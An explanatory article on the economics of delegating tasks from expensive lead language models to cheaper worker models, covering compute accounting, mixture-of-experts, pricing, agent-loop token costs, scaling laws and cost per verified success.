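# Delegating work from large language models to smaller ones, and how much capability each model size gives per unit of compute

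## What do size, compute and cost mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what should come next, one small piece at a time. Developers offer models in many sizes and at very different prices. Because a model can call other software, it can pass part of a job to a second model. A common arrangement pairs an expensive model, which holds the whole task and decides what to hand out (the lead model), with a cheaper one that does single pieces of it (the worker model). *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a trial in which Cursor, the maker of a programming editor, had frontier models (the most capable ones available) plan a large coding job while cheaper models wrote the code. Judging whether this division is worthwhile requires measures of a model's size and of how much computation it does. Prices have to be considered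 separately because they don't exactly follow either measure.

### Tokens, parameters and operations

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer is about 700 words. Other tokenizers split text differently, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) counts training text in bytes instead. For the same reason, the same page can cost different amounts to process with two models that have the same price per token.

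The parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model, and their count, N, is its size. Almost all of them are entries in large tables of weights. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a token costs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP). The derivation in *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-writing model, goes on to training. There the computer first makes this same forward pass, then a backward pass that works out how each weight contributed to the error in the prediction. The backward pass has to compute gradients for the weights and also for the inputs, which carry the error back to the layer before. Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4N and the whole training step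 6N per token. With D training tokens, the two rules of thumb are:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × (tokens processed)

Training uses compute once, while inference uses it whenever anyone runs the model. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. Running it takes a third as many operations per token, so inference will have used as much compute as training once the model has processed three trillion tokens. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that cumulative spending on inference had already matched spending on training, and in some cases exceeded it.

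The rules are approximations that become less accurate as the text (the context) gets longer, because they leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In Kaplan and colleagues' count, attention adds 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. For a model of standard shape, dividing the context length by 12 times the width gives these operations as a fraction of 2N. With a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, that is about 5%. With a width of 8,000 and a context of 96,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as all the parameters together, unless the model is designed to reduce it, as many newer ones are.

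In very small models, a large share of the parameters can sit in the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left that table out of N, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the omission biases estimates for small models.

### Total and active parameters

The models described so far are dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. One example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The reference page *Kimi K2.5* lists 384 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one that all tokens share. About 32 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters, or roughly 3%, are active for any one token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the inference rule uses the number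 of active parameters, because the idle experts do no arithmetic.

The operations needed to write a 1,000-token answer, leaving out attention and the reading of the question, are as follows.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations for 1,000 tokens | Multiple of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion | 2 billion | 4 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Dense, 27 billion | 27 billion | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 13.5 |
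| Dense, 1 trillion (illustrative) | 1 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 500 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion in total | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 16 |

The trillion-parameter mixture does only about 19% more arithmetic than the dense 27-billion model, and about a thirty-first of what a dense model of its own total size would do. But it still needs enough memory to hold all its weights. At one byte per parameter, its 1.04 trillion parameters fill thirteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the 27-billion model fits on one. "Large" can therefore refer to the memory a model needs or the arithmetic it does, and the two can differ by a factor of thirty.

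### Why price is a poor guide to size

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so buyers often take the price per token as a sign of size. Cursor's models show how wrong that guess can be. Composer 2, released in March 2026, cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost ten times as much for both, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor did not name Composer 2's base model at first, but the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later identified it as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same checkpoint, according to Cursor's product page, and has the same base price. So a cheap worker model can have about a trillion parameters. Composer 2.5's low price makes more sense given its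 active parameter count, which is close to that of the 27-billion model in the table.

Price also varies with speed for models of the same size. Cursor sells a faster variant of Composer 2.5, which it says is equally intelligent, at $3.00 and $15.00, six times the standard rate. The fast variant of Composer 2 cost three times the standard rate, so the price of fast service doubled between two models built on the same checkpoint.

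Part of the reason speed costs money lies in memory traffic. A processor has to fetch the weights from memory before it can calculate with them, and one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests from different users. For a dense model on a single processor with short contexts, Erdil puts the time to produce one token for each of b requests at the larger of two terms:

time = max( bytes per parameter × N ÷ memory bandwidth, 2 × N × b ÷ arithmetic speed )

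An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. For the 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, fetching the weights takes 16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The two times are equal at some 300 simultaneous requests. With fewer, the processor is idle most of the time, and that time must still be paid for, so a small model that serves one user can cost far more per token than its operation count suggests. A provider can also make a model faster by spreading it over more processors, but these then lose time waiting for one another. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the plain-language companion to Erdil's paper, identifies this delay as a critical bottleneck. In Erdil's simple model of a large dense system, the fastest possible service takes about three times as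 much processor time per token as the cheapest.

Prices also include the provider's margin. Erdil found that 2024 prices for Llama 3, an open model that any hosting company could offer, were less than twice the rental cost of the processors. Competition limits the margin less when only one company sells a model. Even in the competitive market for Llama 3, price was not proportional to size. The 70-billion-parameter version had 8.75 times as many parameters as the 8-billion one but cost 4.5 times as much, at 90 cents per million tokens against 20 cents.

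A model also has more than one price per token. For Composer 2.5, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists $0.50 per million tokens for input, $0.20 for cached input and $2.50 for output. An output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token, although both take the same amount of arithmetic by the 2N rule. The difference again comes largely from memory traffic, because a processor can read the weights once to process many prompt tokens but must generate an answer one token at a time.

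Cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses per task. Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for it as output. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) studies the setting that controls how much a model reasons, and credits Chen and colleagues with finding that actual costs differ from listed prices. A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task.

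### The agent loop and its bill

Delegated work usually runs as an agent, a model that acts through tools over many rounds. The Composer 2 report defines a run as a series of actions, each of which the model chooses on the basis of the original prompt and every earlier action and response. In practice a round goes like this:

1. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a request from the system instructions, the definitions of the available tools, information about recent files, the user's messages and the task.
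2. The model processes the request and writes an action, usually a tool call such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.
3. The harness carries out the call and collects the response, for example the contents of a file or the result of a test.
4. The harness adds the action and the response to the end of the request and sends the whole of it to the model again.

The rounds continue until the model writes a final message or the harness reaches a limit. The model's parameters do not change during the run, so each request has to include all the information the model needs about the job.

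If the first request has P tokens and each round adds r more, the total input over T rounds is T × P + r × T(T − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per round, 400 of which it generates itself. After 33 rounds, it has generated 13,200 tokens and processed 1,386,000 input tokens. At Composer 2.5's standard rates and without caching, the output costs 3 cents and the input costs 69 cents. With 66 rounds, the input would be 3.6 times as large.

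Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the intermediate results for the unchanged part of a request and charges a lower rate when the same text is sent again. Only an unbroken, unchanged stretch at the start of the request can be reused, and the stored results work for only one model, so a second model has to process the same text afresh. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for writing text to the cache. In the example, if everything except newly added text comes from the cache, the bill falls from about 73 cents to 33. Cached input accounts for 26 of those 33 cents, although the processor repeats almost none of the 2N arithmetic for those tokens. This is another way in which spending does not track compute.

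Measurements of real agents also suggest that input is the largest part of the cost. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests. An average problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. In a closer study of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars. Cost jumped suddenly in rounds that brought in new material, such as opening a file or running tests. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites Vantage data that attribute about 85% of a typical session's cost to input. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 took 33 steps, 14,286 tokens and $0.44 per task on Cursor's own benchmark. Even if all those tokens were output at the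 fast rate, they would cost $0.21, so more than half of the bill must come from tokens outside that count, presumably repeated input.

Whoever builds an agent's harness partly controls what the agent takes in. Katz, O'Keefe and Yee (2026) report in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* that Cursor cut about 66% of its system prompt, loaded rarely used tools only on demand and marked the stable parts of each request for caching. These and other changes to the harness lowered users' token costs by 7%, and Cursor says quality did not fall.

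The choice of model matters more. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems. Runs that cost more were not reliably more accurate either. Across four runs of one agent on the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. When asked to estimate their token use in advance, all eight models underestimated it. A lead model deciding whether a subtask is worth delegating would face the same problem.

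### Failures, repeated attempts and coverage

Cost per verified success is a fairer figure than cost per attempt because the buyer also pays for failed attempts. It is the total spending divided by the number of tasks that passed a check. If an attempt costs 33 cents and 60% of attempts pass, each success costs 55 cents on average.

A cheap model can also try the same problem several times. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

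coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2, five attempts give a coverage of 67% and ten give 89%. The formula holds for a single problem with a fixed p, but it can overestimate coverage when p is an average over many problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average is again 20%, but ten attempts give a coverage of just under 50%, because more attempts don't help with the second half. Researchers therefore measure coverage directly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), for instance, models pass@k as a function of training compute, with separate constants for each value of k.

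By the inference rule, the 2-billion-parameter model can write thirteen answers with the arithmetic that the 27-billion-parameter model uses for one answer of the same length. If the smaller model solves a problem one time in ten, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the thirteen answers is correct. Coverage includes cases where nobody knows which answer is correct, so the extra answers are useful only if there is a reliable way to pick out the correct one.

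## How does capability grow with model size and training compute?

The chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt depends on its size and training. Most of the evidence concerns pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that this probability was typically about 14%. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss doesn't directly measure performance on practical tasks.

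### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with this formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since a text can usually continue in more than one way. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by learning from only D tokens in a limited number of training steps. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have trained.

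The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were a poor fit to their own data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures, and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter as the best ratio, while the original paper's two other methods pointed to about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed the main cause: their fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, and therefore stopped too early. Rounding in the printed version made the fit worse. The new fit agrees with the ratio of 20:

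loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For three models trained on the same trillion tokens, it gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.357 | 0.085 | 2.259 | |
| 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.085 | 2.063 | 0.197 |
| 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.072 | 0.085 | 1.974 | 0.088 |

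Each tenfold increase in size removes 55% of the remaining size term, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Another tenfold increase, to a trillion parameters, would lower the loss by only 0.040. The last row is an extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained no models near 100 billion parameters for the fit. The returns also shrink without the correction, since the two falls are 0.195 and 0.089 with the original constants.

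### How to split a training budget

Suppose a developer can spend C operations on training. By the 6ND rule, N × D must equal C/6, so a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by α% of its value, while the matching cut in D raises the data term by β% of its value. A larger model pays as long as the first effect is bigger. The best split is the point where the two are equal:

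α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). In the new fit the two exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so size and data should grow almost in step, each a little more than threefold for a tenfold budget. A tenfold budget split in this way removes about a third of the loss above E. Halving that part takes nearly 50 times the compute.

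Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They used the same 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. (The new fit puts the optimum for this budget at 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens.) Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher. It also needs only a quarter as much arithmetic per token.

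Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended training very large models on relatively little text. For ten times the compute, their results called for 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the weight updates as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every run. Partway through a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there, so short training looked worse than it is. Many of their models were also very small, which makes the method of counting parameters matter more. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pearce and Song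 that traces part of the disagreement to the embedding table, which Kaplan's team left out of N. In Huang's 60-million-parameter model, embeddings make up 55% of the parameters.

### Why developers train small models for longer

The split above gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but it ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fix the loss and minimise the total compute over the model's lifetime:

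6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The refitted formula predicts the same loss for a model with 34 billion parameters trained on about 640 billion tokens, the combination that reaches that loss with the least training compute. The smaller model takes 5.5 times as much compute to train but less than a quarter as much per token in use, so its total compute is lower once it has processed more than about 11 trillion tokens in use. The formula's constants were fitted to models trained on other text, so these figures illustrate the tradeoff and are not an estimate for Meta's model.

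In the main example of Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens after training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 17% of the total compute. The saving in money can be larger, because processors use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text than when training. Sardana and colleagues assume 1% for generation and 50% for training. Under these assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that processes the same 2 trillion tokens costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, although it takes only 1.3% more operations than the compute-optimal one.

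Developers now use far more training tokens per parameter than in these examples. Huang and colleagues collected the figures for 257 base models, which are models that have only been pre-trained. Among the dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. A recent example is OLMo 3 7B, which was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026).

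Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that the loss kept falling at such ratios, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 1,000 for larger ones. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens. The equivalence above between 8 and 34 billion parameters therefore probably overstates the small model's performance.

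The formula also limits how far extra data can make up for a smaller model. More data shrinks the third term towards zero but does not change the second. With the refitted constants, a model with less than about 15% of the parameters of a compute-optimal one can never reach the same loss, however much data it is trained on. A 2-billion-parameter worker therefore could not match a compute-optimal 27-billion-parameter model by training on more data, if both had the same kind of data and training. The experiments showed no plateau, which is consistent with this because a curve can keep falling towards a limit without reaching it.

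The case for a small model is stronger if users will sample many answers from it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included the number of attempts in the optimisation and gave each model as many attempts as a fixed inference budget allowed. In one comparison at equal training compute, a 37-million-parameter model trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter could make 27 attempts and reached 49.9% coverage on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best model with a Chinchilla-style ratio of tokens to parameters had 455 million parameters, could make two attempts and reached 27.3%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. However, Roberts and colleagues cite earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, and after they fine-tuned their own models, the recommended overtraining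 was somewhat less extreme.

### Newer scaling laws and mixtures of experts

Because the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds its size and data terms, extra parameters bring the same benefit whether data are scarce or plentiful. Recent work suggests that this is too simple. Huang and colleagues replaced the sum with

( X^q + Y^q )^(1/q)

where X is the size term, Y the data term and q a further constant. With q = 1 this is ordinary addition. Their data gave q ≈ 3.7, at which the larger term largely determines the result, so that whichever of size and data is scarcer limits the model. Plain addition left an error about three times as large. The coupled formula, fitted to models of up to 271 million parameters, predicted the losses of a 778-million model to within 0.3%. *Skaling* (2026) uses an equivalent form. On one large set of runs, its error in forecasts for larger models was about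 a third of that of the Chinchilla formula, although it did hardly better in the most distant forecasts.

Coupling would explain why additional data helps heavily overtrained models less than the older formula predicts, since their size term is already larger than their data term. It also makes it harder to treat the constants as universal. Huang and colleagues could not determine E from three model sizes, because the fit gave 0.5, the lowest value they allowed. Sardana and colleagues, using all their runs, found a size exponent of 0.18, compared with 0.34 for Hoffmann's team. Some of this variation comes from differences in training text and model design. Long extrapolations should therefore carry much wider error margins than the decimals in a published formula suggest.

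For mixture-of-experts models, the formula needs to account for both total and active parameters. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone accounted for 93% of the variation in performance among the models studied, and active parameters alone for 64%. When the total stayed the same, activating more of the model improved performance. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) instead holds training compute constant and lets total size vary. It finds that sparser models, in which more of the parameters sit idle for each token, reach a lower loss. At every budget, the best sparse model had more total parameters and fewer active ones.

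Adding experts thus lowers the loss by using more memory instead of more arithmetic. The gain may be a one-time shift, since the theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants and leaves its exponents unchanged. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the best number of active experts at around seven, close to the eight that Kimi K2.5 uses, although the largest models in the study had only 9 billion total parameters.

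### From loss to task scores

Users care about finished tasks, and a steady fall in loss can show up there in very different ways. On many benchmarks, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the loss falls. Roberts and colleagues use the form

accuracy = M / (1 + e^(s × (loss − m)))

where M is the highest accuracy, m the loss at which the model reaches half of it, and s the steepness. Take two invented tasks with M = 1 and s = 20, an easy one with its midpoint at a loss of 2.3 and a hard one with its midpoint at 2.0. The three models in the table above, with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, would score 69%, 99% and almost 100% on the easy task. On the hard one they would score 1%, 22% and 63%. The second tenfold increase lowers the loss less than half as much as the first, yet it adds 40 points on the hard task and almost nothing on the easy one. Diminishing returns in loss are therefore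 compatible with growing returns on a particular task. For the same reason, a cheap model can equal an expensive one on routine work and fail almost completely on something harder.

Gopher and Chinchilla have predicted losses less than 0.03 apart under the refitted formula, but their MMLU scores differ by more than seven points.

Scoring rules can make a jump in capability look sharper. If an answer has 20 tokens that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right 12% of the time. At 95% per token it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Gradual progress on tokens therefore looks like a leap when only whole answers are scored. However, well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity, according to the review of earlier work in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026)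 summarises some of the best-known jumps, which Wei and colleagues reported. On tasks such as modular arithmetic and MMLU, models stayed near chance below about 10²² training operations and improved sharply around 10²³.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined earlier results and found that scores on only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as models grew. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or fell. Changing the pre-training text, the validation text or details of the experiment could change the pattern for the same task. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also points out that different training text leads to different task performance at equal compute.

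Loss is a better guide to capability when models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have equal capability if their pre-training loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This supports comparing models within a family trained on the same data, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a lead model from one company and a worker from another.

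### Stored facts

Some abilities depend on model size more directly than others, most clearly the ability to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models from scratch on synthetic facts so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. One test uses biographies of invented people with randomly chosen attributes. An attribute with 1,024 equally likely values contains ten bits of information, and a whole biography contains about 47.6 bits in the version described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). After training, the experimenters measure how much of this information the model has retained and divide it by the number of parameters.

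The result was about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 2-billion-parameter model could hold about 84 million such biographies, and a 27-billion-parameter model about 1.1 billion. But according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random data instead. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised whatever it can reproduce. Across models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised it until they reached capacity. When the training text exceeded that capacity, they began to generalise, and their memory of individual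 examples declined. The two figures measure different things, since recalling a fact in answer to a question is harder than continuing a memorised string, but in both experiments capacity grew in proportion to model size.

A tenfold larger model can therefore hold about ten times as many facts, even though each tenfold increase improves loss by less than the one before. Both findings can hold if the additional facts are mostly rare ones that seldom help to predict a token. Consistent with this, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models factual recall as a joint function of model size and how often a topic appears. A small model may be enough for common knowledge, but obscure facts require a very large one. Lu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), estimated that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters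 and 100 passes through the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* itself estimates the undisclosed size of commercial models from the facts they can recall.

Reasoning follows parameter count less closely than memorisation does. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning, and also finds that reasoning does not improve steadily as models become sparser. This matters for delegation because a lead model can add missing facts to a worker's brief more easily than it can supply missing reasoning skill.

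### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

All these laws describe pre-training. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training can change task scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. Two models OpenAI released in 2025 are an example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

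Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Developers then began using new post-training methods to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. From limited data, Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the factor varies with the benchmark. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

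GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored at least as high on benchmarks as the scaling trend predicted. The newsletter writer tmychow estimated that trend in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* by fitting a relation between pre-training compute and benchmark scores to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months of one another, and extending it to GPT-4.5. But a smaller model could be the better product. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. So training compute predicted how a model would score when the method stayed much the same, but not which of two models would be more capable when their post-training differed. It also doesn't account for later methods that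 reach the same score with less compute.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so using less compute for the final run did not make development cheaper overall. It is also unclear how to count the compute of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI did not expect the reversal to last. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, at which pace it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

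## Which model size gives the most capability per unit of compute?

Training compute alone doesn't rank models from different developers, but a buyer can compare their cost per verified success. For a single problem, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate this as

cost per verified success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and that the buyer recognises each failure at no cost and then tries again.

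Suppose a large model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so each solved task costs $1.11 on average. A small model costs 5 cents per attempt, a twentieth as much. If it succeeds 30% of the time, a solved task costs only 17 cents. If it succeeds 2% of the time, a solved task costs $2.50, more than twice as much as with the large model. The two models cost the same per solved task if the small one succeeds 4.5% of the time, a twentieth of 90%. In general, the small model costs less per solved task if its price is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. These figures are averages, and the actual cost of a task can be higher. At a 2% success rate, the small model needs 50 attempts on average, but there is a 36% chance that the first 50 all fail.

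The cost of checking answers can reverse the comparison. If a check costs the same for both models and is added to each one's cost per attempt, the small model with the 30% success rate loses its lead once a check costs more than 42.5 cents. At $30 an hour, that pays for 51 seconds of a reviewer's time. Erol and colleagues leave the cost of checking and the damage from wrong answers out of their main figures, although their formula can include both. Checks that let some wrong answers through add to that damage.

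An experiment in the same paper shows how much depends on recognising failures. Erol and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice science questions at random. By the formula, each correct answer cost about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best result from a model that tried to answer. Random guesses are cheap and often right, but useless to someone who can't tell which are right.

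### Results for easy and hard tasks

Erol and colleagues compared ten models, released between May 2024 and January 2025, on six sets of questions. They sampled up to 128 questions from each set and ran each model eight times on each question. If a model never solves a question, the cost per solution is infinite, so they capped the cost of each question at the estimated fee of a human expert. The table gives some of the results, with more detail for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

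| Model | Addition, cost per solved question | GPQA Diamond, cost per solved question | AIME, cost per attempt | AIME, success rate | AIME, cost per solved question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $0.0002 | 12.5% | $15.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.0007 | $10.43 | $0.004 | 31.7% | $8.67 |
| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $0.02 | 77.1% | $2.03 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $0.52 | 72.5% | $2.85 |

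All the models nearly always get two-digit addition right, so the smallest is the cheapest. On the harder sets, the expert's fee is the main cost. The two Llama models show this most clearly, since they belong to one family. On AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model costs less than a sixth as much per correct answer as the 405-billion one, if the average cost of an attempt is divided by the average success rate. But it leaves more questions for the expert, and with the expert's fee included it costs nearly twice as much. The figure that includes the fee is the relevant one for a buyer who needs every question solved, rather than as many correct answers as possible for the money. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with lower Indian wages for the experts, the results shifted slightly towards the cheap models, because failures cost less.

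The success curves from the previous section help explain why the best model size changes with task difficulty. If one attempt by each of the three models uses 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, in proportion to size, the invented easy and hard tasks require the following amounts of compute.

| Parameters | Cost per attempt | Easy task, success rate | Easy task, cost per success | Hard task, success rate | Hard task, cost per success |
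|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 69% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99% | 10 | 22% | 45 |
| 100 billion | 100 | almost 100% | 100 | 63% | 160 |

On the easy task, a larger model has almost no room to improve, so it uses ten times as much compute for hardly any more successes. On the hard task, the first tenfold increase in size multiplies the success rate by about 40, which raises the number of successes per unit of compute. The second tenfold increase lowers that number because it multiplies the success rate by less than three.

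Even on a harder task, the largest of these models would not be the most efficient. When success is rare, the S-shaped curve is close to an exponential, and a lower loss multiplies the success rate by e^(s × fall in loss), where s is the steepness. A model ten times larger gives more successes per unit of compute only if this factor exceeds ten. With s = 20 and a fall in loss of 0.088, the factor is about six. The largest model would be the most efficient on very hard tasks if s were above 26. It would also be the most efficient on the hard task in the table if checking an attempt took more than about 39 units of compute, since it needs the fewest attempts.

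For some work, even the best models succeed too rarely for the formula to be much use. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping and accounting tasks, with eight attempts at each. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest coverage, with at least one fully correct result on 21.5% of the tasks. For the rest, its eight attempts show only that a success would take a lot of compute. At a given budget, models also scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens. Failed attempts can therefore use more compute than successful ones, in which case an estimate of compute per attempt based only on successful runs will be too low.

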